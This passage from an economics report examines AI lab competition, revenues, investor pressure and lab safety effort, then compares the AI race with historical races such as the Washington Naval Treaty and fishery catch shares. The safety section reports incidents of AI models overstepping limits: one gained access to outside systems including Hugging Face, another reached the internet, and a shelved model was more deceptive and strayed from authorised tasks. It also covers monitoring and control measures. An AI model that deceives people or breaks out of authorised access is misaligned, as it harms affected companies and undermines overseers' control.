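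The bottleneck is reportedly TSMC's most advanced chip production. According to one projection, AI chips will take 60% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2026 and 90% in 2027, up from 9% in 2025. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and the big cloud companies hold multi-year contracts for scarce production capacity and memory that a newcomer can't quickly match.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo think that Nvidia and TSMC ration their products at prices well below what buyers would pay, so that the market grows. Some of the profit from scarcity then goes to whoever already has the chips. Google Cloud's results fit this explanation. Its operating profit rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion in a year, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its margin rose from about 24% to 36%. Meanwhile, Anthropic was paying extra for capacity at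 short notice.

Such margins may not last, because they depend partly on the shortage and depreciation will rise as the new servers come into use. AI may also be reducing Alphabet's search revenue, which grew by 12% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the first. Business Standard attributes the slowdown to users who read AI answers instead of following links. If growth had stayed at 19%, search revenue would have been about $4 billion higher. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, Alphabet probably still gained more than it lost, because Google Cloud's operating profit grew by $7.5 billion over the year.

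The labs keep much less. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, and OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar it took in. Still, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, after telling investors to expect about $559 million.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that competition passes most of the new value on to users. This is hard to check because company accounts show what customers paid but not what they would have been willing to pay.

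### Does the winner take most of the market?

Spending heavily to win makes much more sense if customers stay with the winner, which Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt. Facebook keeps its users because their friends are there, but a company that sends text to an AI model can change provider by editing a setting. The two also say that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what labs can charge. When they wrote, a popular Chinese open-weight model cost $1.15 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25.

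Judging by their own numbers, this limit appears weak. Anthropic sold $17 billion of services in one quarter, even though customers could have paid a twentieth of the price for an alternative. Many buyers evidently think a better model is worth much more, at least for work such as programming. A reader's comment on the essay cited a US government evaluation suggesting that Chinese open models are falling further behind.

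Evidence on switching between the leading labs is mixed. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that the customers it had a year earlier now spend nine times as much in total. In September it had more than 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year before. But these figures mainly reflect the overall growth in AI use, and a customer that spends nine times as much with Anthropic can still move its next project to OpenAI.

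Some customers may have switched from Anthropic to OpenAI in the third quarter. Anthropic's growth fell from 144% to 47%, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown to users who disliked some of its recent models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI's business revenue doubled in the same quarter and made up about three quarters of the company's growth. Buyers therefore seem to respond quickly to quality, which makes a lead valuable but hard to keep. Both labs still grew fast, so neither was growing mainly by taking the other's customers.

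In the third quarter, OpenAI's adjusted costs were about $21 billion and Anthropic's about $14 billion, but Anthropic had 63% of their combined revenue. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI serves a huge number of people who pay nothing and some of its spending is meant to win later rounds of competition. Even so, it suggests that market share is less closely tied to spending than in the models where the biggest spender wins everything.

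The best argument for a lasting winner is that AI may soon improve itself. Mowshowitz describes this as Anthropic's core business plan and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that self-improvement could overturn their conclusion. Without it, they expect labs to put every dollar back into the next model to stay ahead. They compare the labs with EMI, a British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, spent all its revenue from the scanner on defending its lead, and by 1980 needed a rescue.

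### Investors as a brake

Companies that pay for AI out of their own profits can ignore their shareholders for a long time, but investors can slow them down once they need outside money. On October 29, the day after Alphabet's results, the four big spenders lost a combined $900 billion in market value. Alphabet accounted for about $500 billion of that, falling 13% in its worst trading day ever.

A lower share price makes it more expensive to fund expansion by selling shares. If Alphabet had planned to raise its $85 billion at the old price, the same number of shares would now bring in about $74 billion. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% in extended trading after its results. Investors may have preferred its positive cash flow, but Microsoft had also beaten analysts' forecasts, while Alphabet and Amazon had missed them.

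The selling continued in November. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on November 5, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026).

Yet in the same month investors gave Anthropic more money than it had asked for. Anthropic had proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Two days later it went public, selling 980 million shares at $83 each for about $81 billion. The Associated Press called it the biggest IPO ever (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). Anthropic already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

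The capital market restrains the AI race unevenly. It holds back companies that investors distrust, which gives their rivals a chance to get ahead. A general fall in AI share prices works more like a rule that applies to every firm, because it makes raising money more expensive for all of them at once, but the effect lasts only as long as investors stay pessimistic.

Share prices don't show whether spending has been excessive. Alphabet lost $500 billion in market value in one day, about two and a half times its planned capital expenditure for the year, so investors must also have been changing their minds about future profits, including those from search. According to Reuters (November 2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, the November 5 fall was partly due to worries that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

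Share prices also change much faster than spending plans. Fortune reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (December 2026) that Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week of the IPO, but by December 4 they were about 45% above it.

Even a perfectly accurate share price would reflect only a firm's value to its owners, given what its rivals do. As in the earlier two-firm race, investors can be right to value a firm less if it alone cuts spending, even if the firms together have overinvested. The price also excludes any gains to users from AI and any dangers it poses to other people.

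## What AI companies' conduct shows about safety effort

No frontier lab publishes a full account of the money, computing power and staff it devotes to safety, so outsiders can't directly check whether competition has reduced that effort.

Even full accounts of safety spending would be hard to interpret. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a lab could count the same researchers as safety staff or product staff. Judging whether a lab spends too little also requires a benchmark. As models of the tradeoff between speed and safety predict, a lab may spend enough to protect its own profits but far too little to protect everyone else.

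### Shares of computing power

One of the few published figures comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which reports that monitoring the company's strongest models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it. If monitored inference took up 30% of a lab's computing power, monitoring it would take only another 6% of the total. The monitoring also benefits OpenAI itself, because it is used to detect data theft and unauthorised access.

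In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that, and by then OpenAI had disbanded it. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, a tenfold growth in its computing power would have reduced the share to 2%. Gan's calibrated model sets safety research's share at 5%, but no lab has disclosed enough to check that assumption.

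Anthropic used to have a rule setting aside 1% of its computing power for elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can in tests of dangerous skills. In October 2024 it replaced the rule with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely attackers, because specific methods go out of date. The new requirement may call for more or less than 1%, but it is much harder for outsiders to check.

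### Testing time and outside grades

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from months. That month, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cited more frequent releases as a reason to rely on automated tests, which slower investigations would check. Good automation can make a short test as informative as a long one, so shorter testing doesn't prove that safety has declined.

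In October 2024 Anthropic also relaxed its testing schedule, requiring a full new assessment after six months of improvements to a trained model instead of three. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to test often rather than well. Both labs' explanations are plausible, but a lab in a hurry would also want these changes.

AI companies have received low safety grades from an independent assessor. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against dangerous AI development, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ in its AI Safety Index and Google DeepMind a C. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep highly capable AI under control. The index relies heavily on what companies disclose, so a company can raise its grade by publishing more. The institute also criticises the companies it grades. In November 2026 it and its chair, Max Tegmark, attacked Anthropic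 for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

Results can be better evidence of safety effort than budgets. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic set a goal in February 2026 to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. It reported success on 6 October 2026. Outsiders can check the date, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself.

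### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies' safety policies offer more direct evidence of competitive pressure. OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. But OpenAI may lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must then meet three conditions:

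- It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The previous framework, from 2023, ruled out releasing any model that remained above "medium" risk after safeguards. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, found experts divided over the revision. OpenAI presented the third condition as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. The condition prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to a reckless rival's level, but if every lab adopted it, one reckless release could let all of them reduce their safeguards to just above that level.

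The first condition restrains OpenAI more for some dangers than for others. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 10% yearly risk that criminals will use it to cause a disaster. If the same criminals would gain little from a second such model, weaker safeguards at OpenAI would hardly raise the total risk. But if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, and each lab has an independent 10% yearly risk of this, the second lab raises the total risk from 10% to 19%.

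Anthropic went further in February 2026 by replacing a commitment in earlier versions of its policy. It had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

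The current version, in force since July 2026, contains three commitments that depend on competitors. They refer to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- **If Anthropic is clearly ahead**, it will delay such a model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
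- **If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures**, it will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary.
- **If a competitor has a significantly better safety measure that would cost Anthropic no more**, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these requires a delay in a close race with at least one careless rival, the situation the race models predict is most dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that knows its rivals' abilities can take only as much care as its lead allows. The second commitment is also easy to escape, because a single careless competitor cancels it. If each of four competitors independently had an 80% chance of being careful enough, there would be only a 41% chance that all four were.

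In the policy's defence, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. GovAI, which researches AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions already warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

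Google DeepMind included a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It wrote that some measures protect society only if all relevant developers take them, and that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

A promise that depends on what rivals do can still be useful. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms keep to a safe pace because each will speed up if the other does. Anthropic's second commitment could work this way if competitors could show one another that they were being careful, but OpenAI's clause can only lower its safeguards. The clauses confirm that the labs expect competition to make safety more of a disadvantage, but they don't show how much less safety work the labs have done as a result.

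### When OpenAI accepted delay

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026, somewhat to its own disadvantage. During internal tests of hacking skills, an unreleased model gained access to outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) links the first pause to this incident. On 7 August, OpenAI also concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

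OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Safety staff now have 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is false, and if they can't, they are expected to stop the activity.

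OpenAI's own policy called for something like this, since it requires a halt to development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The written rule may therefore have had some effect, although OpenAI itself decides when the safeguards are good enough. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and customers had access to the model by 11 September.

In the second, wider pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

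During that pause, OpenAI also confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

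The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. In Gan's model, a racing lab loses 2.75% of what it stands to gain for each month of delay, so it would lose a little over 2% in 25 days. This estimate is rough because some work continued during the pauses and the largest training run was on hold for longer. Even so, a lab that believed every week was decisive would have found it hard to stop for that long.

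### Why it stopped

The four usual explanations fit these events unevenly.

**Customer demand** best explains the shelved release. Companies don't want AI agents that deceive them or exceed their instructions, so OpenAI might have held back GPT-6.1 Astra for commercial reasons alone. Customer demand explains the training pauses less well, because customers don't see how a lab contains a model that isn't yet on sale.

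Concern for reputation fits the pauses better, because the first pause followed a public embarrassment. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, also links OpenAI's more cautious tone to resignations and to widely shared warnings from former researchers. Researchers may leave a lab they no longer trust.

Liability may have mattered because the incident affected an identifiable company that could sue. A lab has much less reason to fear liability for a catastrophe if it could not pay for the damage anyway.

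The law seems to matter less, at least for the decision to stop training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document covering its obligations in California and the European Union, describes some practices under the Preparedness Framework as going beyond current legal requirements.

OpenAI also had a simpler reason to act. A model able to break into other companies' systems could break into OpenAI's too. A pause was also less expensive than it would have been for a lab with idle chips. Demand for Astra was so high in September that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, so any computing power it could move from research to customers would have been useful.

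### Whether rivals gained

There is little sign that OpenAI lost customers in the short run because of the pauses. Its revenue grew about as fast as Anthropic's in the third quarter, which included the first pause and most of the second. But sales in that quarter depended mainly on models OpenAI had already trained. Any loss of customers from the pauses will show up later, when the delayed models would have been on sale.

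*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which OpenAI said the training and evaluation pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a lab holding back alone can fall behind. OpenAI was arguing for shared rules, so it had a reason to emphasise that disadvantage.

Anthropic then slowed down too, pausing the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This could be the response that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict when a rival credibly slows down, but both labs may have reacted to the same rapid progress. The pause applies to releases, so it does not necessarily slow the training of stronger models for internal use.

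Investors don't seem to have punished Anthropic, whose shares were well above their offer price four days after the announcement. Other news may explain the price, and Anthropic had already raised its money in the IPO.

### Evidence of underinvestment and how to test for it

OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face incident are the best evidence that it had done too little before. It had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. After the incident, it required monitoring for all such runs with its stronger models, at considerable expense. The earlier coverage was therefore inadequate by OpenAI's own later standard, even without counting the harm to others. But OpenAI may have underestimated the danger rather than skimped because of competition, and a lab without rivals could have made the same mistake.

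AI companies' conduct fits a moderate version of the prediction that competition reduces safety effort, not the stronger version in which it drives that effort towards zero. Labs do put effort into safety when a danger has become visible or threatens their own business, and they will accept delays of a few weeks. They are much less willing to promise an expensive delay in advance if their rivals might not follow. This evidence comes mainly from two companies that disclose more than most.

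Economists could properly measure how racing affects safety testing if each lab published, for every major model, when the model was ready for testing, how long internal and outside testers had, and when it went on sale. They could then compare models that faced a close rival with those that didn't, much as Hill and Stein did for protein structures. If a lab tested for 60 days without a close rival and 40 days with one, the 20-day difference would be an estimate of the effect of racing, provided the models were about equally risky.

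Such a test would show that labs hurry, but to show that they hurry too much, labs would also have to disclose when testers found each serious fault. If testers were still finding one every few days when the lab released the model, the lab probably stopped testing too early. The missing 20 days may have mattered little if testers had found nothing for three weeks. Labs would also need a common way to report safety spending that separates out work customers pay for.

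Some of the necessary documentation is beginning to appear. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and plans to have outside experts review them with few redactions. It also commissions a roughly annual check on whether it has followed its own procedures, but not on whether those procedures made its models safe.

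## Five past races that were restrained, and how

AI labs rarely promise a long delay that rivals might not match. Navies, fishing crews and cigarette companies have faced the same problem, and a rule that applied to all the rivals sometimes solved it. How well the rule worked depended on what it limited, who enforced it and what the rivals could compete over instead.

### Battleships and the Washington Treaty

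After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning ever larger and more expensive battleships. The prize was command of the sea, which depends on how a fleet compares with its rivals, not on its absolute size. In Tullock's contest, if all three navies halve their spending, each keeps the same chance of winning. Most of the money spent in such a race is therefore wasted from the rivals' joint point of view.

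The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by proposing that the main powers scrap many of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and build no new ones for ten years, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. His list covered 66 ships, many of them unfinished, totaling almost 1.9 million tons. The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that Britain and Japan welcomed the pause in building but objected to the proposed balance between the fleets. The powers took ninety days to turn the proposal into a treaty.

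The treaty of February 1922 fixed the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese capital ships in the ratio 5:5:3. France and Italy each got about a third as much as Britain. These totals were smaller than the existing fleets, so most signatories scrapped large numbers of battleships, according to the U.S. Navy. The treaty also limited each new capital ship to 35,000 tons and each cruiser to 10,000 tons, according to a history lecture from Kansas State University.

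The weaker side had to accept a permanent disadvantage, and the stronger side gave up the chance to win outright. The history blog Naval Gazing (2018) argues that both sides still gained. Japan got far more tonnage than its economy could have supported in an all-out race, while the American and British navies got political protection when their governments wanted to save money. The powers also agreed not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made Japan's smaller fleet safer close to home. The US Navy's senior advisers opposed both the cuts and the limits on bases, but the diplomats overruled them.

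The treaty had no inspectors. Each government had to tell the others when it started and finished each capital ship and how much the ship weighed. A battleship was hard to hide because it spent years in a shipyard, but a ship's weight was much easier to misstate. When an Italian cruiser, the *Gorizia*, docked at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British found that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit. A cruiser that is 15% too heavy upsets the balance much less than an extra battleship would. According to Naval Gazing, the treaty stopped the race and reduced spending on warships even though Japan cheated extensively.

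The navies then competed over cruisers. The treaty limited the size of a cruiser but not how many a country could build (Naval History and Heritage Command, *Washington Naval Treaty*). Navies soon treated the 10,000-ton maximum as the standard size. Pen & Sword's *Warships After Washington* describes a decade with almost no new battleships and much more emphasis on large cruisers. In 1930 a second treaty extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, with separate limits for heavy and light cruisers (EBSCO, *London Naval Treaty*). France and Italy did not accept those limits.

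The system ended when Japan's leaders no longer accepted a lower limit and demanded an equal one. They gave notice of withdrawal in December 1934 and were free of the limits at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the old maximum weight.

The other countries could punish Japan for leaving the treaty only by building more ships themselves. That threat had helped hold the treaty together, much as the threat of a renewed race keeps both firms pacing in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. It was credible because a country had to give two years' notice before leaving and then needed several more years to build a battleship, so its rivals had time to respond. A lab that could secretly prepare a decisive model and release it within weeks would give its rivals no such warning.

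### Fishing boats that raced for a shared quota

American fishery managers used to protect many fish stocks by capping the fleet's total catch and closing the season once the boats reached the cap. A fish belonged to nobody until somebody landed it, so the boats competed for shares of the total. *Slowing the race to fish*, by Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, describes how owners bought bigger boats and engines than they needed. The whole catch reached port at once, so much of it was frozen or canned instead of being sold fresh at a higher price.

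The race was also dangerous. *A Safer Catch?* (Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan) reports that commercial fishing in the United States has a death rate about 30 times the average for all industries, and that severe weather contributed to 61% of fatal vessel accidents between 2000 and 2009. Crews racing for fish went out in storms, carried too much gear and put off repairs until the season closed.

Fishery managers first tried to limit the number of boats. The licensed owners responded by fitting more powerful engines and more gear, which economists call "capital stuffing". Managers then restricted vessel length, horsepower, gear and crew size, and the owners competed in whatever way was left. These limits failed because they didn't change the reward for catching more fish.

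Dividing the prize in advance worked better. Under catch shares, each holder has the right to a fixed part of the total catch and can usually sell that right. A boat then loses much less by waiting for better weather. In an eight-day season, a boat that stayed in port for one day could lose an eighth of its yearly catch to its rivals. With its own quota and a seven-month season, it can catch the same fish the next day.

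| Fishery | Season before | Season after | Boats before | Boats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast sablefish | 8 days | 214 days | 152 | 91 |
| Bristol Bay king crab | 4.5 days | 93 days | 243 | 70 |
| Bering Sea snow and tanner crab | 16 days | 229 days | 188 | 72 |
| Gulf of Mexico red snapper | 99 days | 365 days | 240 | 232 |

These figures, from Pfeiffer and colleagues, are simple averages before and after the change. Birkenbach and colleagues ran a better test, comparing 39 fisheries that adopted catch shares with similar ones that had not. They found strong evidence that catch shares slowed the race on average. But the season became more compressed in a few fisheries, mostly where the species had a low value and boats also caught others.

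Pfeiffer and Gratz measured how catch shares affected safety in the sablefish fishery. Fishing on the windiest days fell by 79%, according to the University of Washington's *Dangerous fishing may be endangered* (2016). The rate of safety incidents reported by the US Coast Guard fell by 87%, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Dangerous fishing may be endangered*. The drop in fishing on windy days is better evidence about racing, because better equipment and training could also have reduced incidents.

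Pfeiffer and colleagues later extended the work to eight fisheries and, for some of them, put a price on caution. They estimated how much expected revenue it would take to persuade a boat to start a trip on a windy day. For small scallop boats the results, in 2015 dollars, were:

| Rule | Revenue needed to go out in high wind |
|---|---|
| Open access with loose catch targets | $2,257 |
| Limited access, with a catch limit for the whole fleet each quarter | $1,531 |
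| Individual quotas | $6,031 |

The quarterly limits seem to have made the race worse. Fishermen accepted the danger for about a third less money than before, because the fishery could close at any time. Under individual quotas, they wanted almost three times as much money to accept it as they had under open access. Compared with another scallop fleet, they also made about 24% fewer trips on windy days.

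A cap on the AI industry's total computing power could have the same flaw if it didn't give each lab a share. Labs would rush to claim capacity before the cap was reached, just as the boats rushed to catch fish before the season closed.

Individual quotas can also increase risk if the old rules had already spread out the work. West Coast groundfish trawlers used to have catch limits for each two-month period. Individual quotas let crews finish sooner and move to other fisheries, and FiskerForum, a trade publication, reports that some took more risks to do so.

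Managers can check compliance fairly easily because fish have to pass through a port, where buyers record what each boat delivers. Logbooks and onboard observers help detect fish that crews throw back. The government can also keep foreign boats out of its waters, so outsiders can't take what the quota holders leave.

Once a boat's catch was fixed, its owner could earn more only by lowering costs or getting a better price. Adjusted for inflation, the average price rose by 29% for sablefish and 21% for red snapper, but fell by 6% for snow and tanner crab. These changes may have had other causes too.

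Not everyone in the industry gained. Seven in ten king crab boats left the fishery, and crew members lost their jobs as a result. Of 285 small scallop boats, only 153 qualified for a quota. Anyone who doesn't receive a share at the start usually has to buy or lease one from someone who did. Critics quoted by Sea Grant, a US research programme on coasts and oceans, say that catch shares concentrate fishing rights in corporations at the expense of small-scale fishermen.

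Of the five cases, the race to fish is the closest parallel to the predicted AI race, because it reduced both profit and safety. The main difference is that a boat that went out in a storm mostly endangered its own crew, so its owner and crew had a strong reason to be careful once caution no longer reduced their catch. An AI lab with a guaranteed market share would still ignore much of the danger to other people.

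### Cigarette advertising after the broadcast ban

Six companies sold over 99% of American cigarettes in the 1970s. They rarely competed on price, so they fought for market share mainly by advertising. In *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* (1979), the political scientist Gideon Doron argued that this advertising persuaded smokers to change brands but created few new smokers. If he was right, much of the spending cancelled out, as in the two-firm race at the start.

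To protect young people, Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from January 1971. In July 1969, the cigarette companies' representative had already told the Senate that they would stop broadcasting advertisements by September 1970 if Congress exempted them from antitrust law. Without an exemption, an agreement to stop together might have been illegal. The companies also rejected the broadcasters' plan to phase out the advertisements over four years.

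The companies had a second reason to want a ban. Since the late 1960s, regulators had required broadcasters that showed cigarette advertisements to give anti-smoking messages free airtime, worth about $50 million a year. This requirement ended when the advertisements did. Doron adds that a newcomer would find it very hard to launch a national brand without television, so the ban also protected the six companies from new competitors.

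Compliance was easy to check, since anyone with a television could see a violation and broadcasters needed a government licence to stay in business. But the ban covered only one way of competing. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Cigarette Report for 2021* (2023) shows where the money went:

| Spending, in millions of dollars | 1970 | 1975 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television and radio | 219.8 | 0 | 0 |
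| Newspapers | 14.0 | 104.5 | 155.8 |
| Magazines | 50.0 | 131.2 | 148.0 |
| Outdoor advertising | 7.3 | 84.3 | 102.7 |
| Everything else, including promotions | 69.8 | 171.3 | 232.6 |
| Total | 361.0 | 491.3 | 639.1 |

Doron reports that advertising spending fell by $80 million in the first year of the ban. Spending then passed its old level within five years, which Qi (2011) describes as a puzzle in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*. Inflation explains part of this. Consumer prices rose by about 39% between 1970 and 1975, so after inflation the companies spent about 2% less in 1975 than before the ban. By 1976, though, they were spending about 21% more.

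A contest model helps explain both the fall and the recovery in advertising spending. In the model, ε measures how strongly spending affects market share. When ε is 1, six equal firms together spend 83% of the prize's value. If a ban on the most effective kind of advertising cuts ε to 0.5, they spend only 42%. But ε rises again as firms learn to use newspapers and billboards better. The journal version of Qi's paper, *The impact of advertising regulation on industry*, attributes 26% of the increase after the ban to learning and the other 74% to changes in the industry over time.

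The evidence on whether the ban on TV cigarette advertising raised the companies' profits is mixed. *The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency* (Iwasaki and Tremblay, 2009) cites two studies that found a gain and two studies of share prices that did not. One of the studies that found a gain, *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (Eckard, 1991), concludes that the ban reduced competition between the companies. Before the ban, the investment firm Smith Barney predicted that earnings per share would rise by 25% to more than 60%, depending on the company.

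Iwasaki and Tremblay used data from 1963 to 2002 to estimate the cheapest mix of labour, materials, equipment and advertising for a given level of sales, and measured how far the industry was from that mix each year. The industry came closer to it after the ban. They concluded that the companies had gained more from being unable to outspend each other on television than they lost from having fewer ways to advertise. They acknowledge that this is only an indirect test of whether the companies had been in a race.

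The ban may have helped the companies' joint profit but harmed public health. Cigarette sales per person fell by 2.6% a year while the anti-smoking messages were on the air. Between 1970 and 1975, total sales rose by 13%, from 534 billion cigarettes to 603 billion. Doron attributes the rise to the loss of those messages, though population growth and the spread of milder cigarettes probably also contributed.

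In 2021 the companies spent $8.06 billion on advertising and promotion, 86% of it on price discounts to retailers and wholesalers. The discounts are still a cost of rivalry for the companies, but they don't use up resources the way advertisements do, because much of the money presumably reaches smokers as lower prices.

### Trading races that last millionths of a second

High-speed trading firms compete to react first to public news. If the price of American share futures jumps in Chicago, dealers' existing offers for related shares elsewhere become out of date. The first firm to trade on such an offer makes a small, almost certain profit at the dealer's expense. Firms therefore pay for microwave links, special chips and space next to the exchanges' computers. Investors as a group gain almost nothing when prices adjust a few millionths of a second sooner.

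Ordinary market data show only the winners of these races. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (2021), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill obtained every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel an offer. They found about 537 races a day in each share of the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. Races accounted for about 22% of the trading volume in these shares.

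The winner most often beat the next firm by only 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived second but was processed first because of small random delays in the exchange's computers. The average race was worth about £2, which adds up to roughly £107,000 a day across the index. The researchers estimate that the prize for share trading worldwide is about $5 billion a year. The waste is a separate amount that depends on how much firms spend to win that prize. Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses.

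Dealers pass these losses on to investors. Aquilina and colleagues put the profits from races at 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value of all trading outside the races. Investors pay a little over 3 basis points to trade, so removing the races would reduce that cost by about 17%. That figure is calculated from the size of the races, not measured after a reform.

One possible reform is a batch auction, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then executes them all at a single price, instead of handling them one at a time. A firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals gains an advantage only if news breaks so close to an auction that it can react in time and they can't, which happens about once in 10,000 times. Otherwise, several firms can react in time and must compete by offering better prices.

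A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to some or all orders. If ten equally fast firms react to news and one is the dealer trying to cancel its offer, the dealer succeeds only a tenth of the time. If the exchange delays incoming trades but not cancellations, the dealer can succeed nearly every time. The American exchange IEX uses a milder version, which delays all orders by 350 microseconds but lets its own computers update certain offers immediately. US regulators approved this version in 2016, and in 2020 they rejected a plan by the exchange operator Cboe to delay only incoming trades.

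Experience with these reforms is less encouraging than the theory. *The Value of a Millisecond*, a 2017 study of a speed bump on the Canadian exchange Alpha, found that dealers there benefited but trading conditions worsened on other exchanges. Dealers on Alpha could avoid the most harmful trades, which left dealers elsewhere to take them. Taiwan's stock exchange ran batch auctions every few seconds for years, but switched to continuous trading in 2020.

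An exchange can enforce either rule perfectly because its own computers handle every order, but it can't stop races elsewhere. American shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so a single exchange that changes its rules leaves most of the reward for speed in place. Exchanges also sell fast data and space near their computers, which gives them a reason to keep the race going. High-speed trading is a case of partial restraint at best. Between about 2011 and 2021, firms went from measuring their speed in thousandths of a second to millionths or even billionths.

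### The aircraft patent pool of 1917

American aircraft makers had spent years in court over who owned the basic technology of flight. The Wright brothers' patent covered a way of controlling an aeroplane in the air, and their rival Glenn Curtiss held important patents of his own. These patents were valuable because their owner could charge every other manufacturer. By early 1917 the company that held the Wright patent wanted 5% of the price of each aircraft, with a minimum of $10,000 a year. A firm that built ten aircraft a year would have paid at least $1,000 for each.

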